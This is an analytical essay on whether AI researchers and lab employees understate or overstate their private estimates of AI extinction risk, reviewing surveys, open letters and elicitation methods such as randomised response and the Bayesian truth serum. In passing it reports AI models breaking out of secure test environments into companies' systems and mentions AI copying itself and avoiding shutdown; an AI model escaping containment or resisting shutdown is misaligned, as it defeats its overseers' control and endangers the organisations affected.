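Within hours of Coxon's resignation post that September, Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10 percent within the next decade, introducing the estimate with "I personally think". The estimate is his alone, though some reports mistakenly attribute it to Anthropic. His "we" applies only to the belief that extinction is possible. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

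Samuel Marks, who also posted in a personal capacity, thought extinction could come within the next few years, according to Asianet Newsable. He said the industry's tentative plan was to build AI that could align its successors better than humans can align today's systems. He blamed commercial incentives and competition with less careful developers for keeping companies in the race.

### Hidden belief, new evidence or imitation

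The fears of Anthropic's staff were not much of a secret, whereas Kuran's theory implies that they hid them until Coxon made it safe to reveal them. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed Pacing the Frontier by name in July, and Axios notes that some of AI's most influential figures had given similar estimates of the risk for years. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The biggest change in September was that millions of other people heard about these fears.

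Some insiders may still have been saying less in public than in private. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote under the July letter that outsiders suspected the claims about AI's abilities were marketing. The employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

The summer's incidents also gave researchers new reasons to worry. Marks cited models from several developers that had broken out of secure test environments into real companies' systems. Yet only one of the 70 comments under the July letter mentions the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before. At least three commenters say the speed of progress surprised them, including Max Kaufmann of Anthropic, who found it much faster than he had expected even a year earlier. These commenters say their beliefs had changed, whereas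 a cascade of hidden belief can happen without anyone changing their mind. But only about 6 percent of signatories commented, so the rest may have had other reasons.

Imitation could explain when Hubinger and Marks posted, but it doesn't explain well what they wrote. Someone who only wanted to join in had little reason to add, weeks before his employer's planned share listing, that the company had no plan for the central problem. Most likely, both men were already worried, the summer's events gave them more reason to worry, and Coxon's post prompted them to say so to a much larger audience.

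Private estimates collected every month from the same employees would be a better guide. If people had been hiding their fears, the estimates would have been high in the spring and changed little afterward. If the incidents had persuaded them, the estimates would have risen after July. If people were only imitating one another, they would have expressed more worry in public while their private estimates stayed low.

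### Pressure to sign

A letter can make silence awkward too. Once the chief executive and several co-founders have signed, a safety researcher may worry that not signing will look like indifference. Similarly, in Kuran's model, people with mild objections join a movement to protect their reputations once it is large enough. Some signatories would then be endorsing more concern than they feel, which is alarm as defined here.

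The pressure to sign cannot have been overwhelming at Anthropic, where about 90 percent of employees had not signed by the evening of the launch. It may have been stronger among senior safety researchers, whose absence people would notice. The 267 anonymous signatories could not have been seeking credit from colleagues who read the list. Pressure may also have kept people from signing. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing, although its owner, Elon Musk, has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20 percent. Its staff may disagree with the letter, fear for their jobs or be waiting for someone else to go first.

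The organisers could check whether people tended to sign soon after their own manager did. An experiment would be more convincing. Suppose the organisers of the next letter invite 400 employees and show a random half of them which colleagues have already signed. If 60 people in that half sign and only 30 in the other, seeing the names has doubled the number of signatures, either because people felt pressure to sign or because they felt safe enough to.

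An outside pollster could then ask all 90 signatories, anonymously, whether they agree with the letter. If 95 percent agree in both groups, seeing the names mostly reassured people who already agreed. If only 70 percent agree among those who saw the names, roughly half of the 30 extra signatures came from people who did not believe what they signed.

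## What surveys show about private and public views

Proving that AI researchers misstate their beliefs in public would require the same people's answers to the same question, once in secret and once under their own names. Suppose 200 researchers give an average p(doom) of 15 percent in a secret ballot and, a week later, 8 percent to a newspaper that prints their names. This would show reticence in the group as a whole, while a public average above 15 percent would show alarm. Averages can also hide a lot of misreporting. If 50 of the 200 add ten points in public and another 50 subtract ten, the two averages match.

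Nobody appears to have published a study comparing what the same researchers say about AI risk in private and in public. Such a study looks feasible, since some researchers will answer more than once. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that re-interviewed people who had answered in 2016 to see how their forecasts had changed. But the big surveys are anonymous, and the named statements in letters and interviews come mostly from other people responding to different questions.

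### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One question was how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts repeated the question in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

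In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to describe their greatest worry in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Analysed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
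| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| University College London, summer 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6% started it | 4,260 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. When it combined the 1,489 answers from December 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The popular claim that over half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more is therefore true of those who replied.

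Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts measured agreement with statements rather than probability estimates. In it, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a view that someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent could easily hold. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

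All these answers predate the incidents and warnings of 2026. The website Cybernews ran a poll in early October 2026, but it reached only 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. "Plausible" could mean a 2 percent chance to one person and a 60 percent chance to another, so the poll can't show whether the events of the summer changed researchers' estimates.

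### Three percent and over half

The London and AI Impacts results seem to contradict each other because the surveys set different tasks. A researcher might think AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction and be certain that it already helps people spread fake news. She would write 10 if asked for the probability of extinction, but if asked for the one thing that worries her most, she may well write "fake news" because it is happening now. She would then count toward the 51 percent but not the 3 percent.

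AI Impacts found the same pattern among its respondents. In December 2024, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

The 3 percent is also a narrow count, because O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) in separate categories. Adding these brings the total to at most 8.4 percent, which is still a small minority. The true figure may be lower, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

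Researchers can also view AI favorably on balance and still see a substantial chance of disaster. In the London survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

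The London survey is the more useful one for interpreting public silence. Respondents could answer in their own words without having their names published alongside their answers, and about one in 30 named existential risk. If researchers also rarely mention extinction in public, they may be talking about what worries them more. A researcher who reports a high p(doom) in a survey but doesn't raise it in the press is hiding a belief only if they would have raised it had there been no penalty for doing so.

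### How wording changes the answers

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey that Thomas Dietterich refused to answer. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are.

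Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Her team also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. In 2023 the median answer to each version of the extinction question was 5 or 10 percent. These points are a good reply to the suspicion that one loaded question produced the result, but a weaker reply to van Erven, because a respondent who has never considered how AI could kill everyone still has to enter a number.

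Some of the numbers are hard to take literally. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 percent, but it was 10 percent when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Different people answered the two versions, and the more vivid one seems to have drawn higher estimates.

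Forecasts of AI progress depend on wording even more. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap.

People who seldom use probabilities may also write 5 percent when they mean "almost certainly not", which could be one in ten thousand or less. Their survey answers would then be higher than their actual beliefs, without any intent to mislead. Grace acknowledges that critics raise this concern.

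The rise in the median between 2023 and 2024 looks more dramatic than it is, because people favour round numbers. If 51 people out of 100 answer 5 percent and 49 answer 10, the median is 5. If two of the 51 then switch to 10, the median doubles. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The response rate fell from 15 percent to 10, so a slightly different mix of people could also have caused the rise.

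Most important for the question of hidden beliefs, many respondents probably had no p(doom) before they took the survey. Someone who writes 5 percent after thinking for 20 seconds has not been hiding that figure from her colleagues. Most of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had never thought about what AI would be like in 50 years.

### Who replies

About nine in ten researchers invited to the December 2024 survey didn't respond. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent, the share of invited researchers answering 10 percent or higher would be about 5 percent rather than 51. If all of them would have answered 10 percent or higher, the share would be about 95 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot rule them out.

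If the true share of worried researchers were 25 percent, they would need to have replied about three times as often as the others to produce the survey's result, at roughly 20 percent compared with 6.5 percent. If the true share were 10 percent, about 50 percent of the worried researchers would need to have replied, compared with about 5 percent of the rest.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt a difference that large. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, which should attract people who want the money as well as people who want to discuss extinction.

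Grace's best evidence is that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 percent in 2023, the same as everyone else. People motivated by a fear of AI are unlikely to be in that group. The median is therefore hard to attribute to worried volunteers, although they could still have raised the mean or the share of answers above 10 percent. Only about 10 percent of respondents described the subject as a particular interest. Grace thinks safety researchers probably do reply more often, but are too few to affect the results much.

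Some people, including Dietterich, also don't answer because they dislike the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that such objections might explain about a tenth of non-responses, though Grace doubts the share is that high.

Other differences push the result the opposite way. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like these may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers may expect AI to become powerful soon, which could make them more or less worried.

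The London survey has a larger non-response problem. Its 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started it, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4 percent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Grace's criticisms of their survey are therefore reasonable, but she has an obvious interest in the comparison.

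Estimates can be much higher when an audience selects itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same extinction question from people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, roughly ten times the median in the 2023 survey.

Results from panels of specialists need similar care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) required its 272 experts to have experience in roles such as AI safety or governance, or to have published on AI risk. They rated 18 of 24 risks as more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. The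 ratings were anonymous and can't be compared with what anyone says in public about human extinction.

### What lab employees say in private

The surveys have the worst coverage of frontier labs, where contracts and shares give people the strongest reasons to be careful about what they say. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading companies now publish less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks frontier lab staff are probably under-represented.

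The closest thing to a private poll of lab staff is in a 2024 report by Gladstone AI, a small American company that the US State Department paid to study the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It asked some experts at frontier labs for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their estimates ranged from 4 to 20 percent.

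These estimates for a single year were far higher than what labs were telling the public at the time, which suggests reticence. No such incident occurred that year, but that was the most likely result even if the true chance was 20 percent. Gladstone described the estimates as informal and probably biased. Its report called for drastic limits on AI development, and readers cannot tell how the company chose whom to ask, or whether the same people would have refused to give those figures under their own names.

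By September 2026, at least one senior insider, Paul Christiano, had publicly given a similar estimate of 4 percent for the following year. That matches the bottom of Gladstone's private range, although the two estimates cover different events and years.

Jacob Coxon claims that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is more direct evidence because he compared the same people in both settings. He also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of downplaying how powerful their systems could become, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the companies are doing the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. But he gave no private figures, so nobody can check the size of the difference.

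The London survey points weakly in the other direction. Researchers at firms were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Their answers were anonymous, so they had no need to say this to please an employer. But they worked for all kinds of companies, and probably few of them worked on frontier models.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has also asked lab employees to take a survey, but it does not seem to have published full results. Questions about whistleblowing would in any case measure how safe employees feel about speaking rather than how dangerous they think AI is.

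In AE Studio's 2024 survey, about 125 alignment researchers gave their own views and predicted how others in the field would answer. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as hard work and the ability to collaborate. So people in a small field can misjudge one another even on a subject that carries little risk. The survey did not compare predicted and actual views on p(doom), where respondents might be more accurate because they discuss it so often.

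AI Impacts came close to running the same test in 2023, when it asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything. Forty-four percent said "not much," 46 percent said a moderate amount and 10 percent said a lot. AI Impacts didn't ask what they thought the typical researcher believed, so the results can't show whether they had judged that view correctly.

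### Anonymous answers and signed names

Far more researchers give a high probability of AI catastrophe in surveys than sign a public warning. More than 350 people first signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. They would make up less than 2 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted for a survey that autumn, even if all of them had been on its list. Between 38 and 51 percent of those who replied to the survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

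The missing signatures are poor evidence that most worried researchers are afraid to sign. The organisers cannot have asked all 20,000. Some who put the risk at 10 percent may have disliked the comparison with nuclear war, distrusted the chief executives who signed, or thought that open letters achieve nothing. People also ignore most requests from strangers. Even when a survey paid researchers and left their names out of the results, 85 percent did not complete it.

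The July 2026 letter from lab employees allows a slightly better comparison, because everyone endorsed the same text. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by launch, 267 withheld their names. If names had been required, the letter might have lost nearly a quarter of its signatories. Those 267 may have feared their employer, a future employer or abuse on social media, and were not necessarily more worried about AI than those who gave their names.

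### What the gap looks like in each group

The evidence suggests some reticence among a worried minority of university researchers. Dan Hendrycks left extinction out of a paper because he expected a cold reception, and researchers at a 2023 conference reportedly felt marginalised for discussing it. In surveys, a p(doom) of 5 or 10 percent is common, even among people who have barely thought about the matter. The surveys don't show that most academics are hiding such a figure, and the London answers suggest that many care more about other problems. The average size of any gap between private and public views is unknown. Because a change of wording can double the median, comparing a survey with a separate set of public statements could not reliably detect even a twofold difference.

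Before 2026, lab staff probably tended to understate their concerns in public, judging by Gladstone's interviews, the contracts and Coxon's account. This evidence shows the direction of the gap between private and public views better than its size, and it comes mostly from people who wanted the danger taken more seriously. The gap has presumably narrowed among those who spoke out this year, since employees such as Evan Hubinger now give extinction estimates above 10 percent under their own names. The accusation that lab staff exaggerate the risk would need support from private answers showing that they believe it to be lower than they say. Nobody has produced such answers, and no one seems to have collected private answers that could confirm or refute the accusation.

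Famous researchers are harder to classify because some of them have two estimates. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent because people he respected thought it was lower. Taking their views into account is reasonable, and he explained it openly, so the lower figure need not be a sign of reticence. He could give either number in a survey that asks only for "your probability". This September he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

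Estimates of the risk are higher in safety communities, but it is unclear whether members overstate or understate their private views. At a February 2026 summit of leaders in the field, 59 attendees gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One critic complained that the organisers had favoured guests who shared their outlook. If so, the high figure would reflect who was invited rather than pressure to sound alarmed. Members who privately put the risk at 2 percent have a reason to keep quiet, as do some who put it at 95 percent. No survey has compared what members of either group tell pollsters with what they tell friends.

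There seem to be no survey results for the staff of UK AISI or CAISI. CAISI reportedly faces limits on what it may publish, which makes reticence there plausible. But those limits apply to test results, and the testers' own estimates of catastrophic risk could be higher or lower than the public assumes.

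## Ways to elicit sincere judgements of AI risk

Surveys of AI researchers mostly rely on a promise not to link answers to names. An engineer whose company has built a tool to find leakers may not trust that promise. Even if she does, she gains nothing by thinking hard about the question or admitting a view that embarrasses her. Statisticians and economists have devised methods that protect respondents better or reward them for honesty, though mostly for other subjects, such as drug use or cheating in research.

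### Answers that don't give the respondent away

In *Randomized Response* (1965), the economist Stanley Warner proposed randomizing answers to sensitive questions. Each respondent reads a statement such as "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is at least 10 percent" and spins a spinner that only she can see. If it lands on "true", which happens with probability q, she answers truthfully. Otherwise she gives the opposite answer.

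If a share π of the group really agrees, the share saying yes will be qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π). The pollster knows q and can count the yeses, so he can work out

π = (share saying yes − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1).

With q at 0.75 and 40 percent saying yes, the true share is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30 percent.

Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but a manager who saw one would still learn something. If he knew that 30 percent of the staff agree, a yes should raise his estimate of the chance that this employee agrees from 30 percent to 56 percent with q at 0.75, but only to 39 percent with q at 0.6. The lower q protects respondents more but makes the result less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.4 points for a direct question, 3.1 points with q at 0.75 and 7.9 points with q at 0.6.

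The loss of precision is worth accepting if people lie when asked directly. Suppose 30 percent of a lab's staff agree with the statement but a third of them deny it. A direct question will give an estimate of about 20 percent however many people the pollster asks, while the spinner will give about 30. Warner acknowledged that this advantage depends on people following the instructions. If a cautious tenth of the staff say no whatever the spinner shows, the share of yes answers falls from 40 percent to 36 and the estimate drops from 30 percent to 22.

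Bryn Rosenfeld and two colleagues checked randomised response against the official count of a 2011 abortion referendum in Mississippi. When they asked voters directly, too few admitted opposing the anti-abortion measure, and randomised response came much closer to the real result. Lab staff might be harder than Mississippi voters to convince that their answers are private, because they know that a website can record where its own spinner stopped, so the pollster should let them roll their own dice.

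A list experiment hides individual answers without using a spinner. The pollster randomly splits respondents into two groups and shows one group four harmless statements, such as "I have a PhD" and "I cycle to work". The other group sees the same four plus the statement about extinction. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 1.8 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the difference implies that 30 percent agree with the added statement. The method doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all five, since a count of five reveals their answer. Variation in responses to the harmless statements also adds a lot of noise to the estimate.

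| Method | Standard error with 1,000 people | People needed to match a direct question to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.4 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response (q = 0.75) | 3.1 points | about 4,600 |
| List experiment | 6.3 points | about 19,000 |

(The true share is 30 percent, everyone follows the instructions, and the counts in each list group have a standard deviation of 1.)

A list experiment that precise would need far more people than Anthropic employs. Both methods also estimate only the share of a group that agrees with a statement, so they can't compare one researcher's private p(doom) with what she tells a newspaper. Nor do they help when a respondent has never thought about the question, because she will be guessing even if her answer is hidden.

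### Truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how the whole group will answer. Her score for giving answer k is

ln(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p_j is her own prediction. The first part of the score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, which Prelec calls "surprisingly common". The second part reaches its maximum, zero, when she predicts the shares exactly. The positive number α sets how much her prediction counts.

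Suppose a survey asks 100 lab employees whether they put p(doom) at 10 percent or more. The 40 who say yes predicted that 35 percent of respondents would say yes, and the 60 who say no predicted that 20 percent would. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25 percent for yes and 74 percent for no. A yes answer therefore scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no answer scores −0.20.

The formula works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried employee expects more worry among her colleagues than a calm one does, so she thinks the average prediction will be lower than the true share of yes answers. To her, yes is therefore the answer most likely to prove surprisingly common, and a calm colleague can reason the same way about no. Prelec showed that in a large group, honesty is then each person's best strategy if the others are honest too.

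Prelec and two colleagues later tried the method on scientists. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at American universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 replied. The researchers could not pay anonymous respondents for their scores, so they told one group that the size of a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice would depend on how truthful the answers were. They promised the other group a donation with no such condition.

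In the truth serum group, 22.5 percent admitted that they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6 percent in the other group. The truth serum group also admitted more often to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted (35 percent compared with 27) and to falsifying data (1.7 percent compared with 0.6), but so few people admitted falsification that chance could explain that difference. The incentive made little difference for practices that most respondents thought defensible. Anonymity alone does not seem to have made respondents fully honest about the more shameful practices. The study can't separate the effect of the donation from the effect of asking people to be truthful.

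Nobody knew what the psychologists had really done. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which the researchers knew the truth, because a third of the brand names and scientific terms they asked people to recognise did not exist. In these tests, the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

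A pollster could not assume that higher estimates of AI risk are more honest. When psychologists are surveyed about their own misconduct, more confessions probably mean more honest answers, because few would confess to something they had not done. But a researcher may be embarrassed to report a high p(doom) in one department or a low one at a safety nonprofit.

Pluralistic ignorance could also defeat the incentive. Suppose a worried engineer thinks almost none of her colleagues share her worry. She predicts that 5 percent of them will say yes, but expects them to predict 20 percent. She would then expect yes to be rarer than predicted, and could raise her expected score by saying no. Even without the scoring, the prediction question would be worth asking as a test for pluralistic ignorance.

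### Paying for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports exactly what she believes. The Brier score, for example, charges her the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 10 percent and reports r, her expected charge is

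0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r².

If a forecaster believes the probability is 10 percent, her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.090, when the probability she reports, r, is also 10 percent. It rises to 0.096 if she reports 2 percent and 0.130 if she reports 30 percent. If the rule penalized the difference itself rather than its square, her expected penalty would be 0.1(1 − r) + 0.9r, and she would do best by reporting zero.

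Small payments for accuracy will not overcome strong pressure to misreport. If the pollster multiplies the Brier score by $1,000, a researcher who says 2 percent when she believes 10 can expect to lose only $6.40, a small sum to give up to avoid trouble at work. People who dislike financial risk also have a reason to move their reports toward 50 percent. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman 2009) shows how to correct for such attitudes and tests the correction on forecasts of share prices.

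The Brier score does not elicit sincere forecasts of human extinction. Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction, so the forecaster pays only if humanity survives. She then pays r², where r is the probability of extinction she reported, which gives her a financial incentive to report zero whatever she believes.

One alternative is to ask about events whose outcomes will be known within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on the Mathematical Olympiad and on other measures. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given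 probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent. Such questions reward honesty about benchmarks, but a forecaster can answer them sincerely and still misstate her p(doom).

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts when the actual outcome is unavailable. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, suggest dividing skilled forecasters into two panels and paying each forecaster according to how close she comes to the other panel's median. If she expects that panel to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth.

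They tested this with 1,284 online participants and ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19, all of which resolved within a month. One group competed for prizes by predicting the real outcomes, and another by predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery that did not depend on accuracy. The median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. A broader measure of accuracy slightly favoured the group that competed on real outcomes. Rewarding people for matching the superforecasters therefore worked nearly as well as rewarding them for matching the real outcomes, at least on questions that would soon be resolved.

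Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could cheat. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can all write zero and win without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, they have to do it too to match her. A forecaster may also ignore something only she knows, because she doubts that the other panel, whose estimate she is trying to match, will find it. Large teams that share information reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other panel has a 10 percent chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5 percent.

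Shared reticence is harder to fix. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster wants to be close to both the truth and the other forecasts, so her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. A lab researcher who believes the risk is 30 percent, expects the panel to say 2 percent and gives both aims equal weight would report 16 percent. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased. In practice, they recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records, but nobody has a track record on extinction. The prize would therefore reward panellists for understating the risk if they all expect one another to understate it, and for exaggerating if they expect exaggeration.

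The institute's tournament nevertheless used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend it to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. They think modest improvements in judgment could save an enormous number of lives in expectation, even if they only affected planning one to five years ahead.

### Bets on the end of the world

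In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays first so that the pessimist can enjoy the money before the predicted disaster. In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI will end the world by 1 January 2030. If any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan 2017).

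The bet reveals little about what either man believes, although it looks like a costly signal from both. If Caplan wins, he doubles his money in 13 years, a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. If he could otherwise earn 2 percent, the bet is worth taking as long as he puts the chance of doom by 2030 below about 35 percent. He described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

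Yudkowsky's side of the bet is even less informative. He could have borrowed the $100 from a bank instead, and he wouldn't have had to repay that loan either if the world ended. If the bank charged less than 5.5 percent interest after inflation, the loan was the better deal whether he put the chance of doom at 1 percent or 90 percent. In a comment under the announcement, he wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's streak of winning bets to save the world, having lost two large bets himself in 2016.

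Caplan has since made a second bet. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that he paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who supports the protest group PauseAI, and that Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at 19 percent a year or more. Someone who wanted only the money could probably find a cheaper loan, so he presumably also wanted to make a point. In an earlier bet, for €10,000, Colbourn's opponent sent the stake to PauseAI. One argument in the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* is that the sum had to be large to show how serious the bettor was. Colbourn's bets are fairly good evidence that he is sincere, but his opponents' terms did not require him to reveal a probability.

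Caplan adds that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, though he thinks a sincere one would. This is a reasonable challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 10 percent has, by their own estimate, a 90 percent chance of having to repay the debt, and would be foolish to borrow that way.

### Bringing opponents together

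If people are exaggerating for effect, long private arguments with well-informed opponents might bring their estimates closer together. The 2022 tournament gave 169 people several rounds in which to persuade one another, and rewarded accurate forecasts and good arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports large disagreements and minimal convergence. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the median superforecaster's figure. For the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the median was 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters.

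The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about AI.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
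|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

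(An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse of population or output that lasts at least a million years.)

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but arguments may not have caused this. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

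The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics generally distrusted long chains of theoretical argument but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. It would be worth asking those 11 people again after the agent attacks of 2026.

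The collaboration is decent evidence that both groups sincerely disagreed. It is hard to fake a view for 80 hours in front of opponents who keep asking for reasons, and doing so would have won participants little publicity, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote them only anonymously. The collaboration does not show how common either view is, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts.

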